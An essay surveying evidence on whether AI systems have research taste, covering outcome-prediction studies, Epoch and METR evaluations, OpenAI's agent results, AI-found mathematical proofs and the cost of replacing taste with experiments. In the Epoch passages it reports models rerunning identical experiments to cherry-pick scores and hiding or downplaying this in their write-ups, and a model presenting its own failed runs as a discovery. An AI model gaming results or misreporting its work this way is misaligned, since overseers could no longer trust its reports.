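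AI also helps people with scored tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours and either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

### Models that predict research results

Developers can also train taste directly by having a model predict the results of past experiments. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's summary, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The models identified the real version 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the summaries also described the question and the method, so the study tested only whether the models knew what an experiment was likely to find.

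In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues came closer to testing the choice of experiments. They collected pairs of ideas for the same research goal from published papers, and the task was to pick the one that had performed better in tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

| Test | Predictor | Correct |
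|---|---|---|
| Ideas about language processing | 25 human experts | 48.9% |
| Ideas about language processing | Trained system | 64.4% |
| All 1,585 published test pairs | o3 and other untrained models | About 50% |
| All 1,585 published test pairs | Trained system | 77% |
| Unpublished ideas | Trained system | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than a coin flip, while the system gained useful skill from a few thousand examples with known outcomes. This suggests that the ideas contained valid cues that researchers had not learned. The result is weaker evidence about researchers working on their own projects, because they know far more about the details than someone reading a short description of an unfamiliar idea.

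These accuracies give an estimate of how many experiments the system could replace. If the quality of ideas and the system's errors both follow bell curves, then at 63.6% accuracy, the idea it ranks highest out of 100 would be about as good as the best of four random ideas after perfect testing. At 77%, it would be about as good as the best of 20. A predictor like this can therefore replace some experiments, but a laboratory would still have to run many.

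*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on the research community's preferences instead of experimental results, using 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one highly cited and one not. The model was better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at predicting which paper had more citations, even in fields it had not trained on. The researchers then used its predictions to train a second model to propose ideas, which were rated higher than the baseline models' ideas. Matching papers by field and date removes distortions from those two factors, but the training still rewards whatever is fashionable within a field.

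Ratings of an untested idea can be badly wrong. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. In earlier work, reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the researchers carried out the ideas, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. A system whose only feedback was ratings of untested ideas would learn to propose ideas that sound good.

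### Tests of whole research projects

Few tests cover all four parts of research taste at once. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their work with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time, which cost thousands of dollars.

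Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models were also poor at judging, or at least reporting, whether their results were real. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable 5 identified the problem when it described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

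Newer models whose training data probably included descriptions of SDPO did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but wrongly abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The comparison is demanding because SDPO was a success that somebody chose to publish. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. One method is also a small sample, so the result shows that these models could not reliably match a good human innovation, but it is weaker evidence of how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

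In July 2026 Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested models on questions whose answers can't be graded with a single score, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Researchers who had written two unpublished papers wrote down the questions those papers addressed. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

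AI as Normal Technology reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both agents stopped after spending less than half of their budget for AI use.

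The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two papers, and some of the researchers are prominent sceptics about rapid AI progress, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. Still, specific errors in the logs support the verdict. The agents left so much of their money unspent that more would not have helped, but a better surrounding program that prompted them to reconsider might have helped.

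Epoch found similar weaknesses when it tested models on its own everyday work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models against the standards for human staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, Astra limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

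In the November edition, Hong found that newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, still fell short of the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem if a developer wants a model to grade its own research during training, because the grades would reward its existing habits.

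### Automated research inside the companies

OpenAI's figures from its own laboratory are more favourable, though they mostly concern tasks that people have already defined. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, measured how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

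| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March | Completed in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers gave the agents different tasks in March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. This code is easier to test than a research idea, so poor feedback cannot explain every weakness.

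People still made most of the larger choices. In its September report, OpenAI classified what its agents wrote and found that very little of it was high-level planning. That is weak evidence by itself, because choosing a question takes far fewer words than writing a program. The interviews in the November report are more informative. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development had come from people. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

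This is roughly the order that researchers expected. Those interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. But AI may not need good ideas of its own to speed up development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and it may not apply to research with less definite goals.

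### Mathematics as a test case

Writing proofs is one part of mathematical research that has become an almost perfectly kind learning environment. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An AI system can therefore attempt millions of proofs and get feedback within minutes on whether each one is valid, with almost no noise and no need for human opinion.

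AI has progressed very fast in mathematics. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on an early stage, when AI had helped to solve about fifty open problems from a long list and was "knocking off the easiest" of them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's *Milestone* page describes as central to discrete geometry. The 80-year-old conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

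No system could prove such a theorem by trying every sequence of steps. If each step offers just ten options, a 100-step proof has 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes. The models must therefore be very good at recognising promising approaches, which is the mathematical equivalent of choosing the next experiment. Alpöge supplied some of this judgement for the Riemann hypothesis, although he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

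However, people had chosen both questions long before, and mathematicians already agreed they were important. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

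The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the distinction. It first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, which a computer could check but no person could read. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days. Both prove the same theorem, but a mathematician is much more likely to learn something from the shorter one. A developer could reward short proofs, or intermediate results that turn out to be useful in other proofs. Those rewards would be proxies too, and a system that optimised them hard enough might produce proofs that are short but baffling.

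Computer checking also helps only where people use it. In October OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and most other sciences. It has automatic scores, but every test uses computing power, the results are noisy, and a method that raises the score may not be useful for anything else.

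### Replacing taste with experiments

A company with enough computing power could make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. If a fraction *p* of its ideas work, the number of tests it needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

which is about 3 ÷ p when p is small. The table assumes that chip time costs $2 an hour. A small test takes 30 hours of it, a medium test takes 3,000 hours (all that Epoch gave each model), and a large test takes five million hours:

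| Ideas that work | Tests needed | Small tests ($60) | Medium tests ($6,000) | Large tests ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $1,700 | $170,000 | $290 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $18,000 | $1.8 million | $3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $180,000 | $18 million | $30 billion |

A company could easily afford to have research taste a hundred times worse than its rival's if its experiments were small, but the same gap would cost it almost $30 billion if they were large. This helps explain why automated systems do so well on tasks that can be scored quickly, and why the reliability of small experiments matters so much.

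Random noise adds fewer tests to a search than one might expect. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works, and a test approves 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. After one round of testing 1,000 ideas, about 50 bad ones survive. Two more rounds of testing the survivors add only about 5% to the number of tests and leave, on average, about one bad idea per eight such searches. However, the good idea passes all three rounds only about half the time.

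Repeating small tests does not help with ideas that work only on small models, or only on large ones. Nor does it help with methods that show no benefit until several parts are in place. If a method needs three changes, each with ten possible versions, and only one combination works, a search that drops every idea after its first failure will never find it. Trying all 1,000 combinations would cost $60,000 with small tests and $10 billion with large ones. A researcher with good taste might see from a failed experiment that two of the three parts were right. Fable 5.1 could not do this even for a method it had probably read about.

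Experiments can replace the choice of a question only if somebody has already decided what to measure. This is a serious limit in fundamental science, where many of the best questions have no score. It may slow AI development less, because companies know several things they want to improve, such as the cost of training and performance on programming tasks. A system could improve these measures for years without choosing an original question.
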